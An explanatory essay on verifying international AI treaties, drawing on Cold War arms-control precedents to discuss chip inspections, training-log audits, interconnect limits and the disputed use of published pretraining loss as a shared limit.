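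Protecting such signals in a treaty with many members would also be new. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. All ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, were in treaties between two parties. Most members of a larger treaty would have no satellites and would have to trust other countries' pictures. But wider membership could solve a problem the United States had in 1979. Turkey was not a party to SALT II, so it could not cite the treaty if Moscow objected to American spy flights. A country that hosted monitoring equipment under an AI treaty could cite a treaty it had signed.

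### Why a limit on encryption would do little

SALT II limited the encryption of missile-test telemetry, which the Soviets had to broadcast. Nobody broadcasts the loss curve of a training run, so banning its encryption would give outsiders no new information.

The main exception is the traffic between sites that train one model together, which carries updates to the model's parameters. Reading it would reveal far too much, because a listener who recorded every update and knew the starting parameters and the training program's settings could add up the updates to obtain the finished model. By contrast, American analysts who read a Soviet missile's acceleration channel could estimate its throw-weight but could not build the missile.

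Encryption on these lines also protects customers' messages and other companies' data. A narrower rule that banned encryption only where it impeded verification would lead to the same dispute as in 1983, because outsiders could not tell which encrypted streams belonged to a training run.

### Declared sites and inspectors

Under the START approach, each government would first declare its data centres and chips. Inspectors would then visit to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

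A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 km of the server. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

The draft treaty would require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. A group of 16 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so it would need about 200 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the former US executive order. To finish within a year, a developer evading the treaty would have to hide at least 200 such groups and coordinate them over slow connections.

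Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence that could show this, and Scher and Thiergart add a limit on connections. The table lists the readiness and weaknesses they report for each.

| Evidence | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Some versions are common, but not secure enough | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
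| Devices that record traffic between chips | Inspectors could add them to existing chips after more research | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power sensors, with partial re-running of logged work | Unsolved technical problems | Probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Slow connections between small groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology | Needs physical access and continued monitoring |
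| Whistleblowers | Ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Little preparation needed | Some people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Governments already do it | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Slow connections would work because answering users takes much less traffic than training. A group of 128 chips producing a million word fragments a second, at four bytes each, would send 32 megabits a second. The two sites training together in the earlier example would need 16 terabits a second, 500,000 times as much. Even if they combined their results only every hundredth step, they would need 5,000 times as much traffic as the group serving users.

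Researchers differ on how soon the more technical methods could work. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they examined needed years of research, although governments could probably design and test one monitoring device in under two years. Baker and colleagues thought cheats could probably get round the chip-based and sensor-based methods until that research made substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is more optimistic and estimates that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by building a data centre that both sides had checked. Scher and Thiergart called such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

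These estimates also assume that AI development keeps roughly its present form. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on AI training, which a coalition led by the United States and China would verify by tracking chips and their use. Its proponents believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that new AI capabilities or training methods could make it less effective.

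### Checking a training log

The nearest counterpart to START's telemetry tapes is a log of the work a site's chips have done. Inspectors could check the log by repeating parts of that work.

Suppose a company divides a training run into 10,000 segments and saves a snapshot of the model after each one. An inspector picks a segment at random, loads the snapshot from before it, repeats the computation on the same data, and compares the result with the next snapshot. If 5 per cent of the segments were false, the chance that 60 random checks would all miss them would be 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5 per cent. Sixty segments are 0.6 per cent of the run, so for a run that used 100,000 chips for 100 days, the checks would occupy 600 chips for the same period.

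In practice, the results would not match exactly, because chips add numbers in varying orders and round them off differently. The check would have to allow small differences, which a cheat might exploit. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

Repeating logged work also can't reveal work that the company left out of the log. To find that, inspectors would have to account for all the chip time. The site in the example has 10 million chip-days. If the log covers 94 per cent of them, the rest would be enough for about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations at normal efficiency, well short of 10²⁶. But if a company had ten such sites, the unexplained time would be enough for a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Power readings would be only a weak check on the log, because they can't rule out hidden work.

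Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a similar log for checking whether AI companies have slowed down. Each company would record the user, chip type, time and data of every job. It would sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of computing used to improve capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent. They argue that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

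Companies would also have a strong motive to describe restricted work as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one so that safety research can continue, and would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. The dispute over the SS-25 was also about what to count, as the Soviets argued that a package of test instruments should not be included in the missile's throw-weight.

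No method would remove all doubt, so governments would have to decide how much to accept. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares this with the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, in which the two sides proposed numbers of inspections based on political judgement rather than seismology. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

Governments would also have to decide who could order an inspection. The draft treaty requires a majority vote of a 15-member council. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that suspicious readings trigger inspections automatically, because governments have seldom demanded an inspection of a country with a powerful patron. They also worry about staffing, since inspectors at existing agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

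### What the records would give away

Under START, engineers had to name only a few kinds of telemetry channel. AI records are harder to divide this way because the strongest evidence of what a company did is often the information it most wants to keep secret.

| What inspectors want to check | What they would need | What else it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Declarations and visits | Where the most valuable sites are |
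| Size of a training run | Records of chip time and network traffic | How efficiently the company trains, and how it divides its chips between research and customers |
| Whether the logged training took place | Code, data and snapshots | The company's methods and the model itself |
| Whether chips only served users | Records of requests | Customers' identities and perhaps their conversations |

The last row is a problem for Dean and Larsen's log, which includes transcripts of conversations except for customers whose contracts forbid storing them.

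The usual proposal is for the company to load its snapshots into a data centre that both sides have checked. A program approved by both sides would repeat the work there, and inspectors would see only "match" or "no match". Nvidia's chips already have a feature that can restrict them to approved programs, but Scher and Thiergart warn that it may not withstand a government's attack. A leak would be more serious than it was with American missile tapes, which gave Russian analysts some information about a missile, because anyone who stole the last snapshot would have the model itself.

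The side checking compliance has secrets too, as the United States did in 1983 when it would not name the channels it needed. Such secrecy would matter less for power meters or satellite images of data centres, because researchers have published much of what these can detect. A government would be more anxious to protect spies inside a laboratory or access to the laboratory's network. If it discovered a violation that way, it would have to choose, as Perry described in 1977, between leaving the violation unchallenged and exposing a source.

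### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published some of the data that outsiders can't collect. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), disclosed how well the company's models predicted text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. He acknowledged that this showed competitors where OpenAI stood.

A model reads text in fragments called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That is a perplexity of 2.7, meaning the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally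 likely tokens. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the data for the evaluator METR. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

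On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggested in *gw's Shortform* that the jump might be a one-time catch-up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and may have applied two years of accumulated research at once in 2026. The published curve fits both a one-time catch-up and a lasting acceleration. American analysts had a similar problem with the SS-8, whose telemetry fitted both a small missile and a large one.

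The way a model divides up text can also distort comparisons. If two models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same file, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,100, their average losses are 1.00 and 0.91. At OpenAI's old pace, that difference would look like four years of progress. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by dividing both totals by the same number of tokens, but outsiders can't do this when the test code is private. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI changed how it split text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers feared that the figures did not account for this. OpenAI also admitted that its test sample was small.

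Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own curve. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but argued that it had serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan also pointed out that companies' loss figures cannot be compared because each company measures loss on its own code. He expected that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Similarly, SALT I limited launchers, and both countries went on adding warheads to each missile.

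Even for the same kind of task, a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models answer ten questions that each have two possible answers. The first assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9 on eight questions and 0.02 on the other two. The second assigns it 0.6 on seven questions and 0.4 on the other three. The first model gets eight questions right and the second gets seven, but the first has a loss of 0.87 and the second 0.63, because the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

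Tests of what models can do would avoid some of these problems, but they are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Two capability indices also show no break in their 2026 trends to match the one in OpenAI's loss. As a possible explanation, METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

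### Checking a published figure

OpenAI had no limit to stay under when it published its figures, so it had little reason to make its models look weaker than they were. Under Pachocki's proposal, a company close to a limit would have a reason to do so. It could test its model on unusually difficult code, measure the loss before training had finished, or leave out its strongest model. Since each company would use its own private code, outsiders would have trouble noticing this.

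The Rupture Brief points out that neither Pachocki's essay nor one that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published on 30 November names an outside verifier. Kaplan's essay does suggest outside checks, including evaluators who work inside the companies. Such an evaluator could bring text that no company had seen, run each company's model on it, and report only the loss, corrected for the number of tokens. This would protect the model and make the companies' figures easier to compare.

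The evaluator would also need to know that the company had supplied the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the code and parameters under test with those of the model the company trained or offers to users. But a company could secretly train a stronger model, and to rule that out, inspectors would again have to account for all its chip time. A limit on loss would therefore need much the same inspections as a limit on the size of training runs.

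Within one country, the law could help by deterring false reports. Dean and Larsen want companies to report through channels that punish false statements, beginning with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later including financial disclosures. They still expect some risk of deception by executives, or of conspiracies that the executives don't know about. Rival governments have no court that could punish each other's companies for false reports. Under START, the Americans could compare the Soviet tapes of missile tests with their own recordings, so they didn't need such a court. Outsiders have no such recording of OpenAI's training runs. To judge whether OpenAI's published curve was plausible, gw had to rely on release dates, executives' remarks and outside estimates of how long large runs take.
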